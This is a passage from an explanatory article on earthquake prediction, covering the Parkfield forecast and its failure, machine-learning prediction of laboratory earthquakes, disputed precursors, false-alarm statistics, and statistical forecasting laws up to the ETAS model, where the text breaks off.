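The line puts the seventh earthquake at the beginning of 1988. The five dates scatter around the line by only about 1.1 years, but extending the line to a seventh earthquake raises the standard error to about 1.6 years. With so few points, a 95 percent range has to extend 3.18 standard errors, or 5.2 years, to either side. Bakun and Lindh therefore gave the date as 1988.0 ± 5.2 and expected the earthquake before 1993.

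The model allows early earthquakes but not late ones, because the fault has to slip once stress reaches the limit. A long delay would therefore show that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

The weakest assumption was that 1934 was an exception. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5.0 foreshock had set off the 1934 earthquake 55 hours later, because the foreshock's rupture ran towards the place where the main earthquake started. But a similar magnitude 4.9 earthquake in 1975 did not set off a main earthquake. They admitted they could not explain the difference, and that the early date of the 1934 earthquake might be a statistical fluctuation.

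They also warned in a note that the 95 percent range had "extremely limited" significance because it rested on so few earthquakes. The same note gives two probabilities lower than the famous 95 percent: 67 percent by spring 1993 from another method, and 31 percent if earthquakes happen at random at their average rate.

### Why the window was so narrow

Without the special treatment of 1934, one could treat the five intervals as an ordinary sample. Their standard deviation is 7.2 years. If intervals follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent range for the next one is

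21.9 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 21.9 ± 22 years

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five intervals give only a rough estimate of the spread. The square root allows for the error in the mean. Counting from June 1966, the range runs from 1966 to 2010. It has the same centre as Bakun and Lindh's window, 1988, but is four times as wide and includes 2004. Both calculations use the same earthquake dates, so the narrow window came from the model.

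Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc. He estimated that a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of 60 ± 20 percent for 1985 to 1993.

Savage argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) that even an earthquake on time would not have been good evidence for the 1985 model. An earthquake before 1993 had a 95 percent chance if Bakun and Lindh were right and about 60 percent otherwise, so it would have raised the odds in favour of their model by a factor of only 95/60, or 1.6. The chance of no earthquake was 5 percent if they were right and about 40 percent otherwise, so the absence of one lowered the odds by a factor of 8.

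Savage also pointed out that the window should have closed sooner. In 1985 the earthquake had not yet happened, so only the late end of the range mattered. A one-sided 95 percent limit requires 2.35 standard errors instead of 3.18, which moves the deadline to October 1991.

Other statisticians got different answers from nearly the same dates. In *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, Roeloffs and Langbein compare three estimates of the chance of an earthquake before 1995, given that none had happened by October 1993. The first assumes that Parkfield's intervals vary as much as those in a worldwide collection of similar sequences, and gives 30 percent. The second uses the larger variation seen at Parkfield and gives 15 percent. The third adds two smaller earthquakes, from 1877 and 1908, found in historical records. Including them shortens the mean interval to 12.9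 years but makes the intervals so irregular that the probability falls to 9 percent.

### Instruments and alerts

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a panel that advises USGS, endorsed the prediction in 1985. USGS and the state of California then contributed $1 million each to surround the expected rupture with instruments, to record the earthquake from close up and, if possible, warn the public up to three days ahead.

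Eight years later, 21 networks were monitoring the area for signs of the earthquake. Seismometers at 40 sites located every earthquake above magnitude 1. Creep meters, which are wires stretched across the fault, could detect movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. Several times a week, a laser measured the lengths of 18 lines across the area to within a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect changes of about one part per billion over a few hours, or 1 millimetre in 1,000 kilometres. Other networks recorded groundwater levels, magnetic fields, electrical resistance and the gases radon and hydrogen. Another ten networks were in place to record the earthquake itself.

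The plan defined five levels of alert. The highest, level A, followed any earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more within about 5 kilometres of where the 1966 earthquake had started. It came with a public statement that the expected earthquake had a 37 percent chance of happening in the next 72 hours. A USGS report describes how seismologists calculated such figures:

probability = rate of foreshocks / rate of all earthquakes of that size in the same place

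The top line is hard to estimate because only the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had known foreshocks of about magnitude 5, and Bakun and Lindh thought the three earthquakes before those probably had none.

On 20 October 1992, with ten weeks of the window left, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck near the expected starting point. The USGS notified the state's emergency office of a lower-level alert after 18 minutes and raised it to level A six minutes later. Eight minutes after that, the state broadcast the alert to local governments. Some people called for the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, 50 miles away, to shut down. The 72-hour alert ended without a larger earthquake.

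One false alarm could not refute the 37 percent figure. According to Roeloffs and Langbein, the planners expected a level A alert about once every 55 months, and about two in three to be false alarms. However, NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the report of a working group that reviewed the experiment, criticised scientists for saying 37 percent instead of, say, "about a third", which implied a precision they did not have. The group also worried that people would assume the highest alert meant an earthquake was likely.

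The instruments recorded many unusual signals that were not followed by the predicted earthquake. The water level in one well dropped by up to 20 centimetres several times a year, when the nearby fault crept. Elsewhere, scientists had interpreted similar drops as signs of a coming earthquake. Two research groups reported that earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above had become rarer since 1986. One group took this as a warning and predicted that the main earthquake would happen around 1990, and by March 1992 at the latest. USGS seismologists later showed that the apparent decline came from changes in how the network calculated magnitudes.

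### After the window closed

The window closed at the end of 1992. The working group concluded that the 1985 model was too simple. Surveys had shown that the ground moved by different amounts in 1934 and 1966, which conflicts with the assumption that every earthquake is the same. The slip in 1966, or the slow movement after it, extended about 10 kilometres further south than in 1934.

The group's main criticism was that the 95 percent figure assumed the model was correct. It thought Bakun and Lindh should have estimated the chance that the model was wrong and included that in the forecast. Suppose they had given their model an even chance of being right, with a 95 percent probability of an earthquake before 1993 if it was and Savage's 60 percent if it was not. The combined forecast would have been

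0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 ≈ 78 percent

The group still recommended continuing the experiment because it considered Parkfield the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake. Most estimates of the probability were around 10 percent a year. At that rate, there was a 29 percent chance that the earthquake would take at least another 11.7 years, as it did.

As the wait grew longer, the forecast became harder to update. Plate motion was adding stress every year, which seemed to make an earthquake more likely. But each quiet year was evidence that the intervals were longer and less regular than the first five had suggested. Roeloffs and Langbein cite a 1989 calculation by Davis, Jackson and Kagan in which the second effect outweighs the first, so the chance of an earthquake in the coming year falls as the wait goes on. They call this paradoxical because it conflicts with the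 steady build-up of strain.

### The earthquake of 28 September 2004

The earthquake came at 10:17 a.m. on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. It caused no injuries in the thinly populated area. The California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast* reports that the earthquake broke the same section of the fault as the earlier ones and was about the same size. But it started at the southeastern end, near Gold Hill, and ran northwest, whereas the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 had all run southeast.

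The 2004 earthquake had no foreshocks, even of magnitude 0, so nothing triggered a level A alert. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) conclude in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* that none of the instruments recorded a statistically significant signal beforehand. One analysis they cite used strainmeter data to infer that the rupture probably began on a patch less than 30 metres across. That patch probably released less moment than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, or less than 1/500,000 of the whole earthquake's moment.

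Slower slip could still have gone undetected. The strainmeters had recorded a change of at most 20 parts per billion from the magnitude 4.7 earthquake in 1992, in which about a square kilometre of fault slipped by 20 centimetres. Roeloffs and Langbein estimated that if the same slip had taken two or three days instead of seconds, background noise would have hidden the signal.

The reversed direction also weakened some of the original evidence for characteristic earthquakes. Seismologists had thought the earlier earthquakes were identical partly because their seismograms looked alike at distant stations, including one in the Netherlands. The 2004 earthquake's seismogram looked similar there too, even though the rupture had mostly run in the opposite direction. Distant recordings evidently can't show whether two ruptures of this size were the same.

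The shaking was closer to what was expected for an earthquake of that size and location. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the standard formulas for ground motion matched the recordings in both the typical strength of the shaking and how much it varied. The shaking varied widely near the fault, and the peak acceleration at one station was more than twice that of gravity, among the highest ever recorded.

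### Testing models of the fault's timetable

Before the 2004 earthquake, seismologists had used Parkfield to test the time-predictable model. They used surveys of ground movement from before and after the 1966 earthquake to estimate how far the fault had slipped in that earthquake and how quickly it was falling behind the steadily moving rock below.

In one estimate that Roeloffs and Langbein describe, the fault slipped by about 40 centimetres in 1966 and falls behind by 3.3 centimetres a year. The model then gives an interval of

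40 / 3.3 ≈ 12 years

so the next earthquake should have come in about 1978. Other reasonable assumptions about the depth and speed of the movement below give later dates. Murray and Segall worked out how late the date could be while still fitting the survey data, and found that the time-predictable model required an earthquake by 1987. As Harris and Arrowsmith note, every such calculation showed that the fault had made up the slip of 1966 long before 2004.

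A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in 1983 at Coalinga, about 40 kilometres from Parkfield, could have caused some of the delay. It changed the stress on the San Andreas Fault, and researchers have calculated that this could have postponed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years. It doesn't explain the rest of the delay, which was more than a decade.

The related slip-predictable model also failed. It assumes that every earthquake lowers stress to the same level, so a longer wait leads to a larger slip. The 1934 earthquake came after 12 years and the 2004 earthquake after 38. If moment grows in proportion to the wait, the 2004 earthquake should have released about three times as much moment as the 1934 one, which would make its magnitude about 0.3 higher, but both were about magnitude 6. After the 2004 earthquake, the fault kept slipping slowly and released about as much moment as the earthquake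 itself had, but the total was still less than the model predicted.

Some of the missing slip may occur in a much larger earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith suggest that earthquakes like the one in 1857 account for most of the slip in the long run. If so, a magnitude 6 earthquake releases only part of the stress on the fault, and seismologists can't work out the total by adding up only what has built up since the last one.

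These failures matter beyond Parkfield because official hazard estimates in several countries have used the time-predictable model. Few faults are as simple as the one at Parkfield, which is loaded steadily from one side and has no major fault crossing it. If the model fails there, we have little reason to trust it where several faults interact.

### Reproducing the sequence afterwards

Physical models with a law of friction can produce earthquakes that look like those at Parkfield. *Under the Hood of the Earthquake Machine* (Barbot, Lapusta and Avouac, 2012) simulated the fault through entire cycles, including the slow creep, the earthquakes and the slip that follows them. The simulation used friction laws from laboratory experiments, with long time steps between earthquakes and very short ones during them.

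The simulated fault produced magnitude 6 earthquakes at irregular intervals, so the early ones needed no special explanation. The Caltech Tectonics Observatory's account for general readers, *Under the Hood of the Earthquake Machine*, describes two simulated earthquakes that began at opposite ends of the section, 38 years apart, as the 1966 and 2004 earthquakes did. The model also closely matched measurements of ground movement before, during and after the 2004 earthquake.

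This shows that friction and steady loading are enough to explain both the irregular timing and the change of direction. But Barbot and colleagues published the model eight years after the earthquake and set the model's properties using measurements of that earthquake. A fault model has many adjustable quantities, so it may fit one pair of earthquakes and still give the wrong date for the next. To test whether the model can predict earthquakes, someone would have to use it to publish a date or a probability in advance.

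Earlier models of the same kind did make advance predictions, but these were poor. Roeloffs and Langbein describe a 1985 model by Stuart and colleagues in which a strong patch under Parkfield gradually weakens as it slips. Fitted to creep measurements, the model gave a date of 1987 ± 8 years. It also predicted that surface creep would speed up noticeably in the last one to three years before the earthquake. A 1992 version by Tullis and Stuart used rate-and-state friction and predicted that surface strain might change by 5 to 40 parts per billion in the last few days. The earthquake came nine years after the end of the 1985 model's range, and the instruments detected neither the faster creep nor the change in strain.

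### Partial success or plain failure

Seismologists have interpreted the outcome in two ways. Those who worked on the experiment tend to stress how much of the forecast was right. According to CISN, the forecast was right about the place and size of the earthquake, but its timing "clearly failed". CISN adds that, by later standards, the earthquake wasn't late. In most sequences of similar earthquakes, the standard deviation of the intervals is between 0.3 and 0.7 times their mean. For Parkfield, it is 0.44 times the mean with the 2004 earthquake included. With that much variation, a wait of 38 years is not remarkable.

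The experiment achieved its other aim, which was to record the earthquake. A conference abstract, *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, describes the experiment as a success because the instruments were in place when the earthquake happened. In 2006, Harris and Arrowsmith called the earthquake the best recorded in the world.

In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) consider the prediction a clear failure because no significant earthquake happened near Parkfield during the window, and the one that came later differed in character from the one predicted. They also argue that it was too vague in several respects to qualify as a prediction, and that an earthquake fitting its general description could quite easily have happened by chance.

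A simple calculation supports the last point. Suppose magnitude 6 earthquakes happen at Parkfield at random, once every 21.9 years on average. The chance of at least one in the eight years from 1985 to 1993 is

1 − e^(−8/21.9) ≈ 31 percent

and the chance of at least one by September 2004 is 59 percent. An earthquake in 2004 is therefore just what one might expect without any model of stress building up to a limit.

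Jackson and Kagan also suspect that the regular pattern came from how seismologists chose the data. If you pick out earthquakes of about the same size from the records of many faults, some sequences will look regular by chance. The characteristic earthquake model has also done poorly in tests elsewhere. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), the seismologist Nishenko used the model around 1990 to forecast earthquakes in many fault zones, and the forecasts failed. The review concludes that the hypothesis is unsupported and that the Parkfield earthquake disproved the version with regular intervals.

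Another test uses the sizes of earthquakes instead of their timing. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, the number of earthquakes drops tenfold with each unit of magnitude. If magnitude 6 earthquakes are characteristic of a fault, it should have more of them than the law predicts from its smaller ones. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) counted earthquakes around Parkfield from 1967 to 2005 and found no such surplus. The test is weak, though, because Parkfield had only one magnitude 6 earthquake in that period.

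Jackson and Kagan are right that the prediction failed, since the earthquake came nearly 12 years after the window closed. The correct place and size are also weaker evidence for the 1985 model than they seem, because anyone who expected the next earthquake to resemble the earlier ones would have predicted them too. Bakun and Lindh gave a physical explanation for the place, proposing that the rupture ends at a bend and a sideways step in the fault. Later maps of small earthquakes showed that neither feature reaches the depths where earthquakes start, yet the 2004 earthquake stayed within the expected section.

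Knowing the place was still useful. The random model in the calculation above gets its rate from Parkfield's history, so it already includes the fact that magnitude 6 earthquakes keep happening there. Less precise forecasts came true. In 1988 an official working group gave Parkfield a more than 90 percent chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years, the highest for any section of the San Andreas system, and the earthquake came 16 years later.

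The seventh earthquake, in 2004, made the timetable less certain. The six intervals between earthquakes now have a mean of 24.6 years and a standard deviation of 9.3 years. The calculation that gave a range of ± 22 years for the 2004 earthquake now gives 2029 ± 26 years for the next one.

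## Warning signs in the laboratory and on real faults

A precursor is a measurable change that occurs before an earthquake and could warn of it. Nobody can measure stress and strength across a whole fault, so researchers look for signs that depend on them and are easier to measure, such as faint sounds, small earthquakes or slight movements of the ground. This works well in the laboratory. On real faults, researchers have found many possible precursors by looking back after large earthquakes, but none that gives reliable warning.

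### Predicting laboratory earthquakes from sound

Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, trained a computer program to predict when a small artificial fault would slip. The apparatus has three steel blocks side by side, with a 4-millimetre layer of tiny glass beads in each gap. A machine squeezes the blocks together and pushes the middle one down at a steady speed. Stress builds up until the beads give way and the middle block jumps. This jump is the laboratory earthquake. Stress then builds up again, and one experiment can produce hundreds of these cycles.

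A sensor recorded the sound from the beads. The program calculated about 100 statistics for each short stretch of sound, such as how much the signal varied. It then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the time left before the next slip. Each estimate used only one stretch of sound, so the program couldn't count the time since the last slip.

The usual score for such estimates is

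R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect program scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. On slips that were not in its training data, the program scored 0.89, while a method that relied only on the regular timing of the slips scored 0.3. If all the cycles were equally long, these scores would mean typical errors of about 10 percent and 24 percent of a cycle, respectively.

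The program works because the beads shift and creak throughout the cycle, and the sound grows stronger as failure approaches. Researchers had previously dismissed most of this sound as noise. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues think that its variance reveals the current friction and stress, so that a microphone works as a crude stress gauge. In support of this, a program trained under one load still gave accurate predictions under other loads, which changed the time between slips. It could also handle a slip that came unusually early, which the Parkfield timetable could not.

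Researchers have since extended the method. In *Generalizable deep learning models for predicting laboratory earthquakes*, Wang, Xia and colleagues adapted a neural network trained under one set of laboratory conditions to work under others. Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) describes a larger experiment, on a rock fault about a metre long, in which the program learned from tiny foreshocks.

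### A public competition

In 2019 the Los Alamos group and its partners set the same problem as a public competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests. They chose an experiment in which the slips were less regular. *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4,521 teams submitted almost 60,000 entries.

During the competition, teams could see their scores on only 13 percent of the test data. The day before it closed, the leading team's average error on that data was 1.08 seconds. On the other 87 percent, which decided the prizes, the lowest average error was 2.27 seconds. The winners climbed 355 places in the final ranking. Many teams had adjusted their programs to fit the visible scores, a mistake known as overfitting.

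The fault also changed during the experiment, because the layer of beads gradually thinned. The winning team dealt with this by training on the cycles whose sounds most resembled those in the test data. Johnson and colleagues point out that this meant using the test data to choose the training data. Someone predicting a real earthquake couldn't do this, because they would need recordings from the future.

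One of the winning teams found it easier to estimate what fraction of the cycle was left than how many seconds were left. Turning that fraction into a date also requires knowing how long the cycle will last, and at Parkfield the intervals between earthquakes have ranged from 12 to 38 years.

### From the laboratory to real faults

The laboratory fault moves at 5 micrometres a second, or about 160 metres a year, roughly 5,000 times as fast as the San Andreas Fault near Parkfield. It also behaves like a single patch, while a real fault has many patches with different stresses and strengths. The most practical difficulty is the shortage of examples. As *Predicting fault slip via transfer learning* explains, large earthquakes on a natural fault are typically decades to centuries apart, so instruments have usually recorded only part of one cycle.

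One way around this is to train a program mostly on computer simulations of a fault and then adjust it with a small amount of real data. That has worked for laboratory faults. For a real fault, the program would learn whatever friction law and stress the modellers had assumed in the simulation, including their errors.

Researchers can also study faults that slip more often. Parts of the Cascadia subduction zone slip slowly for a few weeks about every 14 months, without strong shaking. *An exponential build-up in seismic energy suggests a months-long nucleation* applied the laboratory method there, using three months of seismic recordings for each estimate. The program easily distinguished times long before a slow slip from times during one. But its estimates of the time remaining until the next slow slip were inaccurate early in the cycle and often stayed the same for long periods.

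The closest test on a fault that produces ordinary earthquakes was at Kīlauea, a volcano in Hawaii. In 2018 the floor of its crater dropped more than 50 times, once every one to three days, and each collapse moved the surrounding fault about as much as a magnitude 5 earthquake. Johnson, Wang and Johnson (2025), in *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement*, adapted a speech-recognition neural network to estimate how far the ground had moved, as measured by satellite positioning, from five minutes of seismic recordings.

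| Task at Kīlauea | R² for ground movement | Start of slip correctly timed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate movement in the last 30 seconds of the recording | 0.63 | 17 of 20 collapses |
| Predict movement in the next 30 seconds | 0.62 | 3 of 20 collapses |

In the first task, the recording already includes the start of the slip, so this is not prediction in the usual sense. In the second, the network usually registered the collapse only after it had begun. The two R² scores are nearly the same because the ground moves slowly for almost the whole cycle. A cycle of one to three days contains 2,880 to 8,640 intervals of 30 seconds, and the slip starts in only one of them, so a program can miss every collapse and still score well.

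The network also did badly in the last 10 to 20 percent of each cycle, when its estimates stopped rising although the ground kept moving. The researchers suspect interference from other volcanic signals, but haven't shown this. They consider predicting the next slip an open question. The seismic signals at Kīlauea contain information about the state of the fault, but so far not enough to give even 30 seconds of reliable warning.

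### Foreshocks at Haicheng and Tangshan

Foreshocks are the most obvious natural precursor, and they may also help determine when the main earthquake happens. *Foreshock-induced slip transients set mainshock nucleation timing* (Fryer, Garagash and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory experiments that a foreshock can briefly speed up the slow slip that leads to the main rupture, and that larger foreshocks speed it up more.

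The best-known successful warning relied on foreshocks. In early February 1975, hundreds of small earthquakes, some strong enough to damage buildings, shook the area around Haicheng, in northeastern China. Local officials in several places told people to leave their homes, and on the evening of 4 February an earthquake of about magnitude 7 destroyed much of the area. About 2,000 people died. Far more would probably have died if everyone had been indoors, but it also helped that many houses had timber frames that resisted collapse and that most people were still awake.

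Haicheng shows that foreshocks can give people time to escape, but not that anyone had a dependable method of prediction. The evacuation was uneven, and officials had no precise prediction of time, place and magnitude for the whole region. In December 1974, another group of small earthquakes in the same province had also led to warnings, but no large earthquake followed. Haicheng is the Chinese case that USGS counts as a forecast rather than a prediction.

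On 28 July 1976, less than 18 months later, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the city of Tangshan, killing about 242,000 people by the official count. Some Chinese seismologists had been worried about the wider region, and at least one county took precautions, but there was no official warning and no series of foreshocks like the one at Haicheng. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake also had no foreshocks, though far better instruments were monitoring the fault.

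Tangshan shows that a warning system based on foreshocks will miss some of the worst earthquakes. Something unusual may still have happened on the fault beforehand, because the instruments of 1976 could have missed slow slip or very small earthquakes.

Conversely, most small earthquakes are not foreshocks. Only about one in twenty is followed within days by a larger earthquake nearby, and usually not a much larger one. Seismologists have found no dependable way to tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the main earthquake happens.

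### The last two hours before large earthquakes

Slow slip before an earthquake would usually move the ground too little for a single GPS station to detect. So in a 2023 paper in *Science*, Bletery and Nocquet combined GPS records from 3,026 stations for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. They describe the method in a follow-up, *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024).

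For each station they calculated g, the movement that slow slip at the future hypocentre would cause there. They multiplied it by the recorded movement u, counting only the part of u in the same direction, and gave noisy stations less weight:

S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

Here σ is the noise at the station, and the sum runs over all stations and earthquakes. S rises if the ground is moving the way slow slip would move it. In the combined record, S rose faster and faster during the last two hours.

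Adding up records helps because random errors partly cancel. With 3,026 equally useful records and independent errors, the signal would be about 55 times (√3,026) clearer than in a single record. But errors at neighbouring GPS stations are not independent. For example, errors in the assumed satellite orbits can make a whole network appear to move together.

If all the stations for one earthquake share the same error, combining 90 earthquakes reduces that error by a factor of at most √90, or about 9. The actual reduction is smaller because the earthquakes are weighted unequally, and the 2010 Baja California earthquake alone contributes 19 percent of the total weight. Based on the published weights, the combined record is equivalent to about 14 equally weighted earthquakes, so it reduces shared errors only about fourfold.

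Geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis after removing the movement shared by the stations in each network. The two-hour signal disappeared, as Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports. In their follow-up, Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the shared movement. They also found that the shared movement alone produced a similar rise.

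They still think the signal may be real. A slow slip would also move distant stations a little, especially if most of them lie on the same side of the earthquake, so subtracting the average movement could remove part of the signal. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to real GPS noise from a day earlier, and this correction removed it too. However, the result depended heavily on which stretch of noise they used, and the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see.

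Bletery and Nocquet's other arguments are stronger. From past records, they estimate that the chance of shared noise producing such a rise just before the earthquakes is well below 1 percent. They also found that the signal was strongest for slip where each earthquake later started and in roughly the direction the fault later slipped. But the signal weakens greatly without the three earthquakes that contribute most to it, and they acknowledge that their tests don't prove that the slip happened.

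Shared noise remains the simpler explanation, because it can reproduce the signal without any slip. Researchers could settle the question by analysing earthquakes since 2023 with the same method and a correction chosen in advance. Even a positive result would not provide a warning system. The method uses each earthquake's location and slip direction, which nobody knows beforehand, and it needs many earthquakes to reveal the signal. The project's web page, *precursory signal*, states that the result cannot be used to predict earthquakes.

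### Patterns in small earthquakes

Another approach looks for changes in how small earthquakes cluster. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026), in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, applied it to the years before five large earthquakes. The team, led from the GFZ Helmholtz Centre for Geosciences in Germany, first linked small earthquakes into families. The distance between an earthquake and an earlier one is

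η = t × r^d × 10^(−bM)

where t is the time between them, r is the distance between their epicentres, and M is the magnitude of the earlier one. The constant d describes how the epicentres are spread out, and b, which is close to 1, describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer with magnitude. Two earthquakes belong to the same family if η is small enough. With b equal to 1, an earthquake can come 100 times later after a magnitude 5 than after a magnitude 3 at the same distance and still count as equally close.

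The researchers then calculated about 100 features of each family, including how concentrated it was and how much strain it released. A standard algorithm, K-means, grouped families with similar features into categories. The algorithm had no information about which families came before a large earthquake. The researchers then ranked the categories from stable to "critical", meaning most like a fault close to failure.

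| Earthquake | Magnitude | When the most critical category appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023 | 7.8 | Mainly in the last eight months |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 | 6.1 | Mainly in the last three months |
| Iquique, Chile, 2014 | 8.1 | In the last two weeks |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 | 6.2 | No critical category before the earthquake |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 | 7.5 | After a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, but not before the main one |

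In Türkiye and at L'Aquila, small families of the critical type had also appeared years earlier. At Amatrice, the small earthquakes became more concentrated in the last two months, but they had done so several times before without a large earthquake following. At Noto, the critical families were aftershocks of the magnitude 6.2 earthquake. Activity then returned to the least critical category and stayed there until the magnitude 7.5 earthquake, so an alarm based on the critical category would have gone off during the aftershocks but not on the day of the larger earthquake.

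Karimpouli and colleagues also went through the records in chronological order. For Türkiye, they defined the categories using data from 2017 to 2019, then checked whether each new family fitted one of them. From mid-2022 the new families no longer fitted well. A similar change appeared about a month before L'Aquila and two weeks before Iquique, but not before Amatrice or Noto.

This is closer to how a warning system would work, but it is not yet a test of one, because the researchers already knew when the earthquakes had happened. An expert would still have to decide whether a new kind of family was dangerous, and the article gives no rate of false alarms. It does show that a method based on small earthquakes can detect unusual activity before some large earthquakes but has nothing to detect before others.

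### Choosing the signal after the earthquake

Claims about precursors often suffer from selection after the event. Once a large earthquake has happened, researchers can search the records for anything unusual, and they have many signals, places and periods to choose from. Suppose they examine 20 unrelated signals, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking unusual in any given month. The chance that at least one looks unusual in the month before the earthquake is

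1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

even if none has anything to do with the fault.

Karimpouli and colleagues picked three of their five earthquakes because earlier studies had already found unusual activity before them. Finding it again with a new method is useful, but doesn't show how common such activity is. Johnson and colleagues note in their article on the competition that published studies favour positive results, so nobody knows how many earthquakes lack precursors.

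An unusual signal may also have an ordinary cause. Episodes of low-frequency vibration resumed about six months before the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. They resembled tremor, a faint shaking that slow slip can produce, but *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake* traced them to cement quarrying.

Machine learning can search far more signals, so it needs stricter tests. *Investigating the predictive power of seismic statistical features using ensemble learning* notes that some papers on earthquake prediction report accuracies above 95 percent, and finds strong evidence of data leakage in some cases, meaning that information from the test data reached the program during training. This can easily happen if researchers assign earthquakes to the training and test sets at random, because aftershocks of one earthquake end up in both. The test data should come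 from a later period than the training data. A review, *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026), repeats such concerns about neural networks and adds that many studies do not compare their results with a suitable simple method.

### Counting false alarms

Even a genuine precursor can be nearly useless if it also appears at other times. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a region has one large earthquake every 100 years on average. A certain signal appears in the week before 80 percent of these earthquakes, and in 2 percent of all other weeks. Over 1,000 years, or 52,000 weeks, the result would be:

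| Invented example | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks just before a large earthquake | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other weeks | 1,040 | 50,950 | 51,990 |

When the signal appears, the chance of a large earthquake in the next week is

8 / (8 + 1,040) ≈ 0.8 percent

The signal raises the chance of an earthquake about 40-fold from its usual 1 in 5,200, but more than 99 percent of alarms would still be false, and the region would have about one false alarm a year. A researcher who looked only at the ten earthquakes would find the signal before eight of them and might think it was an excellent predictor.

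For half the alarms to be correct, the signal could appear in only 8 of the other 51,990 weeks, or once every 125 years. No modern instrument has recorded a fault for that long. Researchers can make up for the short records by watching many faults at once, provided the signal means the same thing on all of them.

The false-alarm rate for real precursors is mostly unknown. *Months-long seismicity transients preceding the 2023 MW 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake, Türkiye*, an earlier study of activity that Karimpouli and colleagues also examined, gives this as one reason why warnings months ahead are not yet possible. Karimpouli and colleagues' records for their five earthquakes cover about 24 years in total. A method that produced no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate as high as one every eight years, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24 years.

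To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to fix the signal and the alarm rule in advance, apply them to every region with suitable instruments, and count every alarm and every missed earthquake. They would also have to show that the method predicts better than ETAS, the standard statistical model in which each earthquake temporarily makes others more likely, because small earthquakes cluster whether or not a large one is coming.

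## What statistical forecasts achieve

Seismologists can forecast earthquakes without knowing the stress or friction on any fault, using only a catalogue of the times, locations and magnitudes of past earthquakes. These forecasts have skill in predicting when and where earthquakes will happen, mainly because earthquakes cluster and keep happening on the same faults, but almost no skill in predicting how large they will be.

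### How often each size occurs

The Gutenberg-Richter law relates the number of earthquakes in a region to their size:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

In the Gutenberg-Richter law, log₁₀ N = a − bM, N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given period, a measures how active the region is, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. If b is 1, they become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, puts b slightly below 1 for large regions, though it varies from place to place. The world has about 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, so a b of 1 implies about 170 of magnitude 6 or more and 1,700 of magnitude 5 or more.

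The law lets seismologists estimate the rate of rare earthquakes from the rate of common ones. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) counts 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more in and around California over 11 years, or about 54 a year. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.95 or more should be 1,000 times rarer, so the region should have one about every 19 years. The method gives no dates, and it fails for the largest magnitudes because faults have limited length.

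### How aftershocks die away

The Omori law, which the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori proposed in 1894 and Tokuji Utsu later generalised, describes how the rate of aftershocks falls with time:

aftershocks per day = K / (t + c)^p

Here t is the number of days since the main earthquake, K sets the overall number of aftershocks, c is a small fraction of a day, and p is usually close to 1. If p is 1, the aftershock rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. Ogata notes that some aftershock sequences have followed the law for more than 120 years.

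K is hard to know in advance. Two nearby earthquakes in Japan, both of magnitude 6.8, differed by a factor of six to seven in how many aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more they produced. Forecasters must therefore estimate K from the first aftershocks, but many of these go undetected because their seismograms overlap. In most sequences the strongest aftershock comes within 24 hours, so forecasters who wait for better data will usually miss the most dangerous period.

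### The ETAS model

The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model applies the Omori law to every earthquake, including aftershocks. With magnitudes written in powers of ten, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(M_i − M₀)) / (t − t_i + c)^p

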